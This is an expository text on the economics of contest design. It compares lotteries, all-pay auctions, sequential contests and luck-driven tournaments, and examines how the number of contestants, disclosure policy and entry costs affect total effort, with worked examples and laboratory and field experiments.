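If contestants value the prize differently and everyone knows their values, including the organiser, the organiser can design a rule for those contestants. With three or more contestants, one such rule lets the contestant with the highest value win only by spending exactly that value. If that contestant spends any other amount, a second wins by spending any positive amount, and a third wins if the second spends nothing. The first contestant spends its full value in every equilibrium, because otherwise the second would always want to spend a smaller positive amount. But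 if the organiser doesn't know the values, no single rule extracts the highest value in every case, even though the contestants know one another's values.

Deng and colleagues find that when several organisers compete for the same contestants and each wants as much effort as possible, they can all choose an exponent of 2 or more in equilibrium, even though this leaves contestants with nothing. Such contests attract fewer people, but the organiser loses less effort this way than it gains from those who come.

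### Costs that rise with effort

The formula with an exponent also covers lotteries in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose n firms earn one ticket for each metre of riverbank they restore, and each firm's cost is the square of its effort in metres. A firm's tickets then equal the square root of its cost, so its cost follows the formula for an exponent of 1/2. For a prize worth 1, total cost is (n − 1)/(2n) and total effort is √((n − 1)/2).

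| | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery: total cost | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Lottery: total effort | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| All-pay auction: total cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All-pay auction: total effort | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 |

With eight or more contestants, the lottery produces more effort than the all-pay auction at less than half the total cost. Contestants in the all-pay auction choose their efforts at random, and the highest efforts are very costly, whereas everyone in the lottery makes the same moderate effort.

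### Taking turns

So far, the firms have chosen their lobbying budgets at the same time. In *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2024), they choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones have spent. The number of firms then matters less than what they can observe.

If the earlier firms have spent a total of Y, the last firm's best response is to spend √(VY) − Y. Once Y exceeds a quarter of V, this amount falls as Y rises, so earlier firms can discourage later ones by spending more. With two firms, the first spends 25, which is a quarter of V. At that point, a small change in its spending would not change the second firm's response, so the total is 50 whether they spend at the same time or in turn.

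The usual method is to work backwards, substituting the last firm's best response into the previous firm's problem and so on, but with more firms the formulas quickly become unmanageable. Hinnosaar instead asks how much the earlier firms must have spent for the contest to end with a given total. Set V = 1 and let X be the final total. The last firm's response means that spending before its turn must have been X². With three firms, applying the same reasoning to the second gives X²(2X − 1) before its turn, and applying it to the first gives

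X²(6X² − 6X + 1).

Nobody has spent anything before the first firm moves, so this must be zero. The only solution consistent with equilibrium is X ≈ 0.789. In thousands of dollars, the three firms spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, compared with 22.2 each when they move at the same time. Even the first firm is worse off, with an expected payoff of 9.6 instead of 11.1.

| Number of firms | Total effort, all at once | Total effort, in sequence |
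|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 95.9 |
| 10 | 90.0 | above 99 |

Four firms moving in sequence therefore spend slightly more in total than ten moving at once. Hinnosaar calculates that 14 in sequence outspend 16,000 at once, because each extra firm in a sequence roughly halves the gap between total spending and V, while in a simultaneous contest the gap is V/n.

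Discouragement raises total effort because later firms cut back by less than earlier firms add. A firm's payoff is its own effort multiplied by V/X − 1, which falls as total effort X rises. If a firm could lower the total by increasing its own effort, both factors would rise, so it would keep increasing its effort. In equilibrium, no firm can still lower the total this way.

Hinnosaar proves that disclosing efforts to later contestants raises total effort in any such contest with three or more contestants. A city that regards lobbying as waste should therefore keep lobbying budgets secret until everyone has chosen, while the organiser of a research contest should publish progress. Hinnosaar cites a study of prediction contests by Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall, in which public leaderboards discouraged some participants but improved the results overall.

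Another way to spread a contest over time is to divide it into several battles, as in a best-of-five series. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort in such a contest stays below the value of the prize. The upper limit on effort approaches that value as the minimum number of battles needed to finish the contest grows.

### When organisers of large contests want a lottery

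Some research funders hold a different kind of lottery, in which effort beyond a required standard does not improve an applicant's chances. The British Academy, for example, draws at random among grant proposals that meet a quality threshold. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) works out when such a lottery maximises total effort. Its model assumes that there are so many identical applicants that no individual affects the competition, that there are enough prizes for a fraction k of them, and that the cost of effort is convex.

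Suppose first that the funder observes effort perfectly and has prizes worth V for a fraction k of applicants. If it rewards the best applicants, competition drives the winners' costs up to V and everyone else stays out. If it instead draws winners at random from those who reach a threshold that costs kV, everyone applies and just breaks even on average. The average cost per applicant is kV in both cases, but because costs are convex, spreading them over everyone produces more effort. If cost equals effort squared, V = 1 and k = 0.25, average effort is 0.25 when the best win and 0.50 with the draw.

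When the funder observes performance with some error, the best rule depends on the size of the error. If the error is small, a little more effort greatly improves an applicant's chance of crossing the threshold. Without a draw, applicants would work so hard that their effort would outweigh the expected benefit of taking part, and some would stay out. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) also finds that effort outweighs the expected benefit in a similar model with quadratic costs when the prize is large enough. A draw among those above the threshold weakens the incentive just enough to keep everyone in. If the error is large, the incentive is already weak, and the funder does best to give the prizes to the highest performers.

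Valvassori Bolgè's result implies that the case for a lottery is strongest when the funder can measure performance precisely. Funders usually justify lotteries on the opposite grounds, saying that they can't tell good proposals apart. But the model covers only effort, and a funder may also use a lottery to save assessment costs or to widen access.

The number of applicants affects effort here through k. Valvassori Bolgè notes that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60 per cent in a year. Suppose a funder saw the same increase in applications, offered the same number of grants and adjusted its threshold to the new odds. If effort were perfectly observed and its cost equalled effort squared, each applicant's effort would fall by about 21 per cent and total effort would rise by about 27 per cent. Total cost would not change, because it equals the combined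 value of the grants.

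## Tournaments decided partly by luck

Suppose the city lets each firm run a coffee stall by the river for a month, and gives the café licence to the firm that sells the most. Sales depend on how hard a firm works and on luck, such as whether tour buses stop near its stall. Chance affects who wins only through sales, unlike in a lottery, where it picks the winner directly.

Economists first used this kind of contest to explain pay inside companies. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, note that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills can hardly have tripled that day. They treat the president's salary as a prize that gives people in junior positions a reason to work. In their model, two workers each choose an effort, and a worker's output is that effort plus a random shock. The worker with the higher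 output earns W₁ and the other earns W₂. In equilibrium, both choose the effort at which

marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0).

Here g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' shocks. It measures how likely the shocks are to be nearly equal, in which case a little more effort would change who wins. If the spread of the shocks doubles, g(0) halves and the workers put in less effort.

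### When a little more effort decides the winner

*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) extends this reasoning to any number of contestants. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 1, the others get nothing, and effort e costs e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e. The contestants' shocks are independent draws from one distribution, with density f(x) and a probability F(x) of falling below x.

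If all k contestants exert the same effort, the one with the largest shock wins. A contestant who adds a small amount d to its effort changes this result only if its shock is below its best rival's by less than d. When the best rival's shock is x, the chance of that is f(x)·d. The marginal benefit of effort is therefore the average of f(x), where x is the highest of k − 1 shocks:

bₖ = (k − 1)·∫ F(x)ᵏ⁻² f(x)² dx.

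Each contestant's equilibrium effort equals bₖ. As more rivals join, the best rival's shock tends to be higher, so the effect on effort depends on how common high shocks are. Each contestant's effort rises with the number of contestants if the density of shocks increases with x, falls if it decreases, and stays the same if it is uniform. Ryvkin and Drugov report that with a symmetric, single-peaked density such as the normal distribution, effort is the same for two and three contestants and falls after that.

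List, Van Soest and colleagues (2014), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, explain the effect by supposing that each firm has either good or bad luck. A firm's effort can decide whether it wins only if it and at least one rival have good luck, or if every firm has bad luck. If the probability of good luck is 80 per cent, the chance that a firm's effort matters rises from 68 per cent with two firms to 80 per cent with four. If the probability is 20 per cent, the chance falls from 68 to 51 per cent, because with more firms a rival is more likely to have good luck when this firm doesn't.

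### Total effort and the failure rate

Total effort is k·bₖ, the sum of the contestants' chances of changing the result with slightly more effort. In any tournament, only the runner-up could have won with slightly more effort, so this sum is the chance that the runner-up finishes just behind the winner.

Suppose the runner-up's shock is x. The winner's shock is then a random draw from all shocks above x, and its density just above x is

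h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)).

Statisticians call this the failure rate, or hazard rate. If x were a machine's age, h(x) would be the rate at which machines that have lasted to that age fail. Ryvkin and Drugov show that with quadratic costs, total effort equals the average failure rate at the second-highest of the k shocks.

This resembles the formula for auctions with independent private values, where the expected total is the average second-highest value. In both cases, adding a contestant affects the total by raising the second-highest draw. A higher draw always increases revenue in the auction, but it increases effort in the tournament only if the failure rate is higher at that draw. The failure rate also appears in auctions, where a type's marginal value is its value minus the inverse of the failure rate, (1 − F)/f.

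The payment identity doesn't determine total effort in the tournament, because contestants choose their efforts before they know their shocks and so have no private types. Each of the k contestants wins with probability 1/k whatever the distribution of luck, but total effort depends heavily on that distribution.

### Three distributions of luck

Consider three distributions of the shock:

- **Uniform.** The shock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The failure rate is 1/(1 − x), which rises without limit near the top of the range.
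- **Exponential.** The shock exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, where e is the mathematical constant. The failure rate is always 1.
- **Pareto with tail index 1.** The shock exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x). The failure rate is also 1/(1 + x), so it falls as x rises.

For the uniform distribution, bₖ is 1, so the formula gives a total of k. For the exponential, the failure rate is always 1, so the total is 1 for any number of contestants. For the Pareto, the failure rate at the runner-up's shock equals the chance that a new shock would exceed it. That chance averages 2/(k + 1), so the total is 2/(k + 1).

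| | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1: total effort | 2.00 | no such equilibrium | no such equilibrium |
| Uniform from 0 to 4: total effort | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Exponential: total effort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential: effort per contestant | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Pareto: total effort | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pareto: effort per contestant | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

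Total effort differs across these cases because the winner's typical lead differs. With uniform luck, a runner-up with a high shock is close to the upper limit, so the winner can't be far ahead. With exponential luck, the winner's lead averages 1 whatever the runner-up's shock. With Pareto luck, the lead over a runner-up with shock x exceeds 1 + x half the time. Adding contestants in the Pareto case tends to raise the runner-up's shock and widen the winner's lead, so close finishes become rarer and effort matters less.

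Ryvkin and Drugov prove that total effort rises with the number of contestants if the random shocks have a rising failure rate, as uniform and normal shocks do, and costs are at least as convex as a quadratic function. Total effort falls with the number of contestants if the failure rate is falling and costs are no more convex than quadratic. The failure rate of log-normal shocks rises and then falls, so total effort falls once the tournament is large enough.

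Falling failure rates are typical of heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few draws are far larger than the rest. Ryvkin and Drugov cite evidence of heavy tails in Amazon book sales, Netflix film ratings and the financial returns on inventions. They suggest that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible in such fields may do better to restrict entry, even if all contestants are equally able.

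The condition on costs matters. If effort costs e³/3 instead of e²/2, total effort under Pareto luck is √(2k/(k + 1)), which rises from 1.15 with two contestants to 1.35 with ten. Each contestant still works less as rivals join, but cuts back by a smaller proportion because the marginal cost of low effort is now lower.

An organiser may care about the best output rather than total effort, for example in a research contest where only the winning design is used. Adding contestants raises the chance that one of them gets a very lucky result. With exponential luck and quadratic costs, the best output averages 2.0 with two contestants and 3.0 with ten, even though total effort is the same. This benefit doesn't always outweigh the fall in individual effort. In one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples, the average best output falls slightly between three and six contestants before it rises again.

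All these totals are for a fixed prize. In an earlier version of their paper, Lazear and Rosen (1979) also consider many contestants, but let competing employers set the prizes. Each employer chooses prizes that make workers exert the efficient effort, at which the marginal cost of effort equals the value of what it produces. Effort per worker therefore doesn't depend on how many workers compete, but the gap between the prizes does. With exponentially distributed luck and all losers paid the same, the gap must be 50% larger for three workers than for two.

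### How much luck a tournament needs

The formula for effort only shows that no contestant gains from a very small change in effort. A contestant might still gain from a larger change, such as making no effort at all.

If luck is uniform from 0 to 1, the predicted effort is 1 per contestant, which costs each of them 1/2. Two contestants each win half the time, so they break even. Three contestants would each win a third of the time and expect to lose 1/6, so any of them would do better to exert no effort. The predicted total of 3 is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is the total of 10 with ten contestants.

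A wider range of luck solves this by reducing effort. If the shock is uniform over a range of width s, each contestant exerts 1/s. Ryvkin and Drugov show that this is an equilibrium if s² is greater than k − 1. To see why it fails when s² is below k − 1, suppose one contestant cuts its effort by a small amount d. It saves about

d/s − d²/2,

and its chance of winning falls by about

d/s − (k − 1)d²/(2s²).

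The first terms cancel, and the remainder is a gain if (k − 1)/s² is greater than 1. With a range from 0 to 4, the equilibrium holds for up to 17 contestants. It fails with more than 17, although contestants following the formula would not expect a loss until there were more than 32.

When luck is uniformly distributed and just large enough to sustain the equilibrium, total effort with k contestants is k/√(k − 1), which is 2.00 for two contestants, 2.12 for three and 3.33 for ten. If effort alone decided the contest, with the same cost function, contestants would randomise their effort and the totals would average 1.89, 2.12 and 2.57. Some luck can therefore raise total effort in a large contest, as a lottery can, because everyone then chooses the same moderate effort.

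Lazear and Rosen recognised the general problem in 1981, writing that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor". Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the shape of the distribution, as well as its spread. With quadratic costs and a prize of 1, the exponential and Pareto equilibria in the table exist for any number of contestants, because individual effort falls quickly enough as rivals join.

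### Luck that multiplies effort

A tour bus might add the same number of customers to any stall, or it might double the sales of whichever stall it visits. In the second case, output is effort multiplied by luck. Ranking stalls by output gives the same order as ranking them by the logarithm of effort plus the logarithm of luck, so the earlier analysis applies to the logarithms.

Tullock's lottery is a tournament decided partly by luck. Ryvkin and Drugov show that if the random shock multiplying each contestant's effort has a particular distribution, each contestant's chance of winning is exactly its share of the tickets. The logarithm of that shock has a failure rate that rises towards the lottery's exponent but never reaches it. This is why total effort in a lottery with linear costs rises as contestants join, but levels off.

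Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, work out exactly which tournaments can be converted to the additive form, including those with several standard production functions from economics. But they warn that the conversion changes the distribution of luck, including its failure rate, so two equivalent tournaments with the same original luck can call for opposite prize structures.

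The effect of the number of contestants on total effort also depends on both how luck is distributed and how it combines with effort. If output is effort multiplied by one plus the Pareto shock from the table, a contestant's marginal benefit from a proportional increase in effort is 1/k, because the logarithm of one plus the shock is exponential. With cost e²/2, the marginal cost of such an increase is e², so each contestant exerts effort 1/√k and total effort is √k. Total effort therefore rises from 1.41 with two contestants to 3.16 with ten, whereas it falls from 0.67 to 0.18 when the same shock is added to effort.

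### Students and trout fishermen

List and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory and at a fishing pond. In the laboratory, 136 students at Tilburg University each chose an effort between 0 and 100, and a computer added a random number between −100 and 100. The student with the highest sum in each group earned 5 euros, and the others earned 2 euros each. Each student's cost of effort was deducted from these earnings. It rose with the square of the effort, reaching 3 euros at an effort of 100.

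Each student played ten rounds in a group of two and ten in a group of four. Half of the sessions started with groups of two and the rest with groups of four. The computer picked one round from each set of ten for payment. The distribution of luck differed between sessions. Under a falling density, a student had a 25 per cent chance of good luck, meaning a positive number. Under a rising density, the chance was 75 per cent. In the remaining sessions, all numbers were equally likely.

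| | Falling density | Uniform density | Rising density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort per student, groups of 2 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Predicted effort per student, groups of 4 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 42.9 |
| Observed effort per student, groups of 2 | 44.2 | 31.9 | 35.5 |
| Observed effort per student, groups of 4 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 35.1 |
| Observed total effort, groups of 2 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
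| Observed total effort, groups of 4 | 107.8 | 117.7 | 140.3 |

Individual effort fell by a large and statistically significant amount under the falling density (p = 0.001). It changed only slightly under the uniform and rising densities, and neither change was statistically significant. The result for the uniform density fits the theory, but the theory predicts a clear rise in effort under the rising density.

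List and colleagues suggest risk aversion as an explanation, which they measured separately by having the students choose between gambles. If all the students had the average degree of risk aversion, predicted effort would rise from 31.3 to 35.5 instead of from 33.3 to 42.9. The introduction to the 2014 paper reports that effort rose with group size under the rising density after controlling for risk attitudes and changes over time. The regression does not show this increase. Compared with students in pairs under uniform luck, students under the rising density exerted 3.6 more units of effort in pairs and 3.2 more in groups of four.

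The students also responded to how the experimenters presented the luck. When students competed in pairs, the falling and rising densities were mirror images and should have led to the same effort, but students exerted 44.2 under one and 35.5 under the other, a difference that was only marginally significant.

For the field experiment, List and colleagues rented a pond at a commercial trout fishery in the Netherlands. They ran four sessions, each with 16 recreational fishermen and four one-hour tournaments that alternated between groups of two and groups of eight. The fisherman who caught the most trout in his group won 10 euros, regardless of the group's size. They measured effort as the number of casts per minute.

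The researchers expected luck at the pond to have a falling density, with bad luck more common than good. Trout swim in schools, and each fisherman could cast only into the water in front of him, so few fishermen had a school within reach at any moment. Data from a pilot session also suggested this pattern.

In the first hour, fishermen in pairs cast 0.72 times a minute and those in groups of eight cast 0.60 times, or 17 per cent less (p < 0.02). The later hours are harder to interpret because the fishermen got tired. When groups grew after the first hour, effort fell significantly (p = 0.02). The fall was less clear when they grew after the second hour (p = 0.09), and effort did not fall when they grew after the third. Effort never changed significantly when groups shrank. In a regression that allows for a different rate of decline in each session, effort fell by about 10 percentage points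 less when groups shrank than when they grew (p = 0.096). In the first 15 minutes of each hour, before anyone could build up a large lead, the difference was 15 points (p = 0.055).

In the published version, List, van Soest and colleagues (2020) describe the two experiments as substantial support for the theory, but that support concerns individual effort. Total effort per tournament rose with group size in both settings. In the laboratory it rose by 22 per cent under the falling density, 84 per cent under the uniform density and 98 per cent under the rising one. At the pond, the first-hour total rose from 1.4 casts a minute in a pair to 4.8 in a group of eight, although the participants fish for pleasure and would have done some of this casting without a prize.

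Ryvkin and Drugov point out that all three laboratory densities have rising failure rates, so their theory also predicts rising totals. Even the falling density has a rising failure rate, because luck can't exceed 100 and a runner-up close to that limit can't be far behind the winner. The pond held 58 trout at the start of each hour, which also limited how far ahead anyone could get by luck. So neither experiment tested the prediction that total effort falls when luck is heavy-tailed.

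### Contestants who choose their own risk

In many contests, participants can choose how much luck affects their output, which Lazear and Rosen's workers can't do. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which a British railway company looked for the best locomotive. One entrant powered its machine with a horse, which made its performance fairly predictable, while another built a novel engine that could have been extremely powerful but could also fail. The winner was *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations.

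In Kim and colleagues' model, each contestant chooses an effort and can add any fair gamble to it. The sum is the contestant's output, which can't fall below zero. With convex costs and a single prize, gambling makes each contestant's chance of winning proportional to its output in equilibrium, up to some maximum output. If the chance rose faster than output over some range, contestants would gamble between the two ends of that range until the chance no longer rose faster.

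Suppose all n contestants exert effort x. A contestant with output y then wins with probability y/(n·x), so an extra unit of effort is worth 1/(n·x) of the prize money. Setting this equal to marginal cost gives the earlier condition that effort times its marginal cost equals 1/n of the prize money. If effort e costs e²/2, total effort is √n. The total is the same when Pareto luck multiplies effort, because in both cases a contestant who cuts its effort by 1 per cent reduces its chance of winning by 1 per cent.

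The amount of luck now depends on the number of contestants, because they choose how to gamble. With two contestants, each exerts an effort of 0.71 and gambles so that its output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.41. With ten, each exerts 0.32 and takes a much riskier gamble, in which its output can reach 3.16 but is below 0.01 more than half the time. These tournaments also don't need a minimum amount of outside luck, because the contestants create as much as they need.

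The model assumes that gambling costs nothing beyond the effort itself. Kim and colleagues argue that even a small cost of risk would make the division of the prize money matter again when effort costs are convex. A single large prize produces the least effort if taking risks is costly, because it encourages the widest gambles, and the most if avoiding risk is costly, as when a manufacturer has to pay to prevent errors.

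## Contests in which the number of rivals is unknown or entry is costly

Contestants often don't know how many rivals they have. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a coding contest, but many were inactive, and Ryvkin and Drugov ask whether Netflix should have disclosed the number of active teams. To see the effect of disclosure, suppose three firms want the café licence and the city tosses a coin. All three may lobby if it lands heads, but if it lands tails, the city picks two at random and only they may lobby. Each firm learns whether it may lobby, but not how many others may.

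### What a contestant can infer from taking part

An outsider would put the chance of a three-firm contest at 1/2, but a firm in the contest should put it at 3/5. If the city holds ten such contests, five with two firms and five with three, 15 of the 25 places are in three-firm contests.

In general, suppose the number of contestants is k with probability pₖ and averages k̄. If all potential contestants are equally likely to take part, each one that does should believe that the number is k with probability

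k·pₖ / k̄.

Beliefs are therefore tilted towards large fields, in proportion to their size.

### Announcing the number

Suppose first that values are private and evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the highest spender wins. If the city announces the number of firms, total effort averages 1/3 with two and 1/2 with three, or 5/12 overall. If it keeps the number secret, a firm of type v wins with probability

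P(v) = (2/5)·v + (3/5)·v²,

and the payment identity gives an effort of

(2/5)·(v²/2) + (3/5)·(2v³/3) = v²/5 + 2v³/5.

This averages 1/6 per firm. With 2.5 firms on average, the expected total is again 5/12.

Announcing the number of rivals changes how much an individual firm spends, but not the expected total. In thousands of dollars, a firm with value 60 spends 15.8 when the number is secret, 18.0 when it knows it has one rival, and 14.4 when it knows it has two. Revenue equivalence guarantees that the expected totals match because the announcement doesn't affect who takes part, the participating firm with the highest value wins either way, and a firm with value 0 gains nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to a comparison of a two-firm contest with a three-firm one, because the set of participants differs.

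The result is the same in a lottery, although the theorem doesn't cover it. If the licence is worth V = 100 to every firm, two firms spend 25.0 each and three spend 22.2 each. The totals are 50.0 and 66.7, which average 58.3. If the number is secret, each firm spends the average of 25.0 and 22.2 weighted by its tilted beliefs, which is 23.3. The expected number of firms is 2.5, so the expected total is again 58.3. If firms overlooked the tilt and thought both sizes equally likely, they would spend 23.6 each, and the expected total would be 59.0 instead of 58.3.

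Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, study lotteries in which each potential contestant takes part with the same independent probability. They also find that disclosing the number of participants doesn't affect expected total effort. As the probability of taking part rises, each participant's spending first rises and then falls, but the expected total rises throughout. With ten potential contestants and a prize of 100, for example, each participant spends 18.9 if the probability is 20 per cent and 9.0 if it is 100 per cent, while the expected total rises from 37.8 to 90. Contestants who don't know the number of participants can together spend more than the prize is worth. When the probability of taking part is 20 per cent, this happens if six or more take part, which has a probability of about 0.6 per cent.

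### An uncertain field and a certain one

Making the number of firms in a lottery contest uncertain, as opposed to keeping it secret, lowers average total effort when the average number of firms stays the same. With a prize of 100, a field equally likely to have two or four firms produces 62.5 on average, while a field of three produces 66.7. Total effort with k firms is V(1 − 1/k), where V is the value of the prize, so losing a firm lowers the total by more than gaining one raises it.

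Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, show that if at least one contestant is sure to take part, total spending is always lower when the number of contestants is uncertain than when it is known to equal its expected value. Kahana and Klunover, in *A note on Poisson contests*, find the same when the number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of at least two, even though there may then be no contestants at all.

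Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that uncertainty about the number of rivals could explain why observed spending on lobbying and similar contests falls so far short of what theory predicts. The effect is large enough only if the number is very uncertain. In the example with two or three firms, uncertainty lowers total spending by about 3 per cent. If there are equally likely to be one or nine firms, total spending averages 44.4, compared with 80 when there are certain to be five.

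Uncertainty about the number of contestants can also raise total effort, and Ryvkin and Drugov find that it does so in tournaments with heavy-tailed luck. In the Pareto case, for example, total effort with k contestants is 2/(k + 1). It averages 0.53 if the field is equally likely to have two or four contestants, compared with 0.50 if it is known to have three.

### When the announcement matters

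Disclosing the number of contestants changes expected total effort when the cost of effort is nonlinear. Suppose two firms each have an independent 50 per cent chance of taking part in a lottery for a prize worth 1. A firm gets one ticket for each metre of riverbank it restores, and its cost is the square of the metres restored. If the city announces how many firms are taking part, a lone firm does nothing and two firms restore 0.35 metres each. Both take part a quarter of the time, so the expected total is 0.18 metres. If the city keeps the number secret, each participating firm restores 0.25 metres. On average one firm takes part, so the expected total is 0.25 metres, or 41 per cent more.

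Total cost averages 1/16 under both policies. Secrecy spreads this cost evenly over the two situations, which produces more effort because costs are convex. Similarly, Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2017), in *On disclosure policies in all-pay auctions with stochastic entry*, find that in all-pay auctions with private information the organiser should conceal the number if costs are convex and disclose it if they are concave. The gain can be small, and in the all-pay auction with two or three firms, squared costs and private values, secrecy raises total effort only from 0.843 to 0.849.

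Fu, Jiao and Lu (2011), in *On disclosure policy in contests with stochastic entry*, consider lotteries in which effort x buys f(x) tickets and costs x. As Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, explains, each of k contestants chooses the effort at which

f(x)/f′(x) = V(k − 1)/k².

If the left-hand side is a straight line, effort is proportional to the right-hand side, so average effort is the same whether or not contestants know k when they choose. The left-hand side is a straight line only when tickets equal effort raised to a power (up to a constant factor), as in Tullock's contest. If it is convex, effort responds less and less as incentives get stronger, and the organiser should conceal the number of contestants. The organiser should disclose the number if the left-hand side is concave. Announcing only a range is never better than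 both concealing the number and disclosing it.

In tournaments where luck is added to effort, neutrality holds for quadratic costs instead of linear ones, because it depends on whether marginal cost is a straight line. Ryvkin and Drugov show that secrecy is better if marginal cost is convex and disclosure is better if it is concave. The distribution of luck doesn't affect which policy is better.

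Neutrality also fails when contestants are risk-averse, because a lost dollar hurts more when a contestant hasn't won the prize. Suppose two firms each have an even chance of taking part in a lottery for $100,000 with linear costs. Each would accept about $38,000 for certain instead of an even chance of the prize, and its attitude to risk doesn't depend on its wealth. A firm that knows it has a rival wins half the time and spends $23,100. A firm that doesn't know whether it has a rival spends $15,000. It expects to win three times in four, so it worries less about paying for nothing. Expected total effort is $11,600 with disclosure and $15,000 with secrecy. If the firms were risk-neutral, it would be $12,500 either way.

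Even with risk-neutral contestants and linear costs, disclosure can matter if the contestants are unequal. *Disclosure policy in Tullock contests with asymmetric stochastic entry* (Fu, Lu and Zhang, 2016) studies two players with different values and different chances of taking part. Suppose one firm values the licence at 100 and the other at 50. If the stronger firm takes part 80 per cent of the time and the weaker 40 per cent, the expected total in a lottery is 10.7 with disclosure and 12.0 with secrecy. With secrecy, the stronger firm holds back because it may have no rival, which makes the contest more even. If the two probabilities are swapped, secrecy makes the contest less even and lowers the expected total to 7.7.

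An organiser may care only about the best entry. Chen, in *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry*, finds that neutrality doesn't extend to the highest effort in an all-pay auction. In the example with two or three firms and private values, the highest effort averages 0.292 with disclosure and 0.290 with secrecy.

An organiser who wants to keep the number of contestants secret must also commit to secrecy before learning the number. Lim and Matros show that an organiser who can decide afterwards always reveals it. In a lottery, each contestant spends most when it knows that there are exactly two, so a city with two firms would disclose the number. Firms would then take silence to mean some other number, which would give a city with three firms a reason to disclose, and so on. Only a city with a single firm would want to stay silent, and that firm would infer that it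 had no rivals. Jiao suggests that an organiser could commit by handing the contest to an independent body, or by relying on its reputation if it holds contests regularly.

### Paying to enter

So far, participation has been random. Suppose instead that two firms choose whether to enter, and each must pay $25,000 for a feasibility study before it can lobby. Each firm knows only its own value, which is again evenly distributed between $0 and $100,000, and both decide at the same time.

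The firm with the lowest value that enters can win only if its rival stays out, so it spends nothing on lobbying. If its value is c, as a fraction of 100, it wins a prize worth c with probability c, and it breaks even when

c² = 1/4.

Only firms with values above 1/2 therefore enter. By the payment identity, an entrant with value v spends v²/2 − 1/8 on lobbying. Counting firms that stay out as spending zero, the average is 1/12 per firm, so the two firms' total effort is 1/6, half of what it was without the entry cost. On average one firm enters and pays the entry cost of 1/4. Total outlay is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 when entry was free.

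The total was also 41⅔ when the city ignored campaigns below $25,000. That rule is the contest's version of a reserve price, the lowest price at which an auctioneer will sell. With either the minimum budget or the study cost, firms with values below 50 stay out, the licence goes to the higher-value entrant, and a firm with value 0 has a payoff of zero. Revenue equivalence therefore applies, and each type's total outlay is the same in both cases. The first $25,000 is part of the firm's lobbying under the minimum budget, while here it pays for a study. If the city charged the same amount as an entry fee, it would collect that money itself.

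The 5/12 here is unrelated to the 5/12 in the contest with two or three firms, which was an average of two totals.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, derive the entry condition for any number n of potential contestants. With evenly spread values and an entry cost of 1/4 it becomes cⁿ = 1/4, which gives the following figures in thousands of dollars:

| | 2 potential entrants | 3 potential entrants | 10 potential entrants |
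|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value that enters | 50.0 | 63.0 | 87.1 |
| Average number that enter | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| Total effort | 16.7 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| Entry costs | 25.0 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| Total outlay | 41.7 | 51.4 | 67.2 |
| Total outlay if entry is free | 33.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

Extra potential entrants still raise total effort, but few of them enter. The entry cost raises total outlay with two or three firms and lowers it with ten. Keeping out types below 50 raises total outlay because their marginal values are negative, but with ten firms the same cost also keeps out types between 50 and 87, whose marginal values are positive.

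Announcing how many firms have entered wouldn't change expected total effort. With two potential entrants, a lone entrant would spend nothing, and two would spend 66.7 in total. Both enter a quarter of the time, so the average is still 16.7. Revealing the entrants' values as well would lower it to 15.2. Boosey and colleagues prove that this kind of disclosure always reduces total effort in all-pay auctions between individuals. When values are public, the entrant with the second-highest value sometimes spends nothing and sometimes beats a firm that values the prize more, so the allocation rule changes even though the same types enter.

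### Entry when everyone values the prize equally

Fu, Jiao and Lu (2011), in *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry*, study entry when the prize is worth a known V to every contestant. If the entry cost D is more than an equal share of the prize, it can't pay for all M potential contestants to enter for certain. In the symmetric equilibrium, each enters with some probability q and expects to gain nothing. Since the prize goes to someone unless nobody enters, the expected total cost of effort is

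V·[1 − (1 − q)ᴹ] − M·q·D.

Suppose the licence is worth 100, entry costs 60, and the highest spender wins. Each of M potential entrants enters with probability q. A firm that enters and spends nothing wins only if no one else enters, so firms are indifferent about entering when 100·(1 − q)ᴹ⁻¹ = 60. With linear costs, expected total effort falls from 16.0 with two potential entrants to 13.0 with three and 10.2 with ten.

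Here total effort falls as the number of potential entrants rises, whereas it rose in the table for private values. The licence is worth 100 to everyone, so an extra potential entrant doesn't raise the winner's value and only makes entry harder to coordinate. The chance that nobody enters rises from 36 per cent with two potential entrants to 57 per cent with ten. Fu and colleagues conclude that an organiser may gain by inviting fewer contestants, even if all are equally able.

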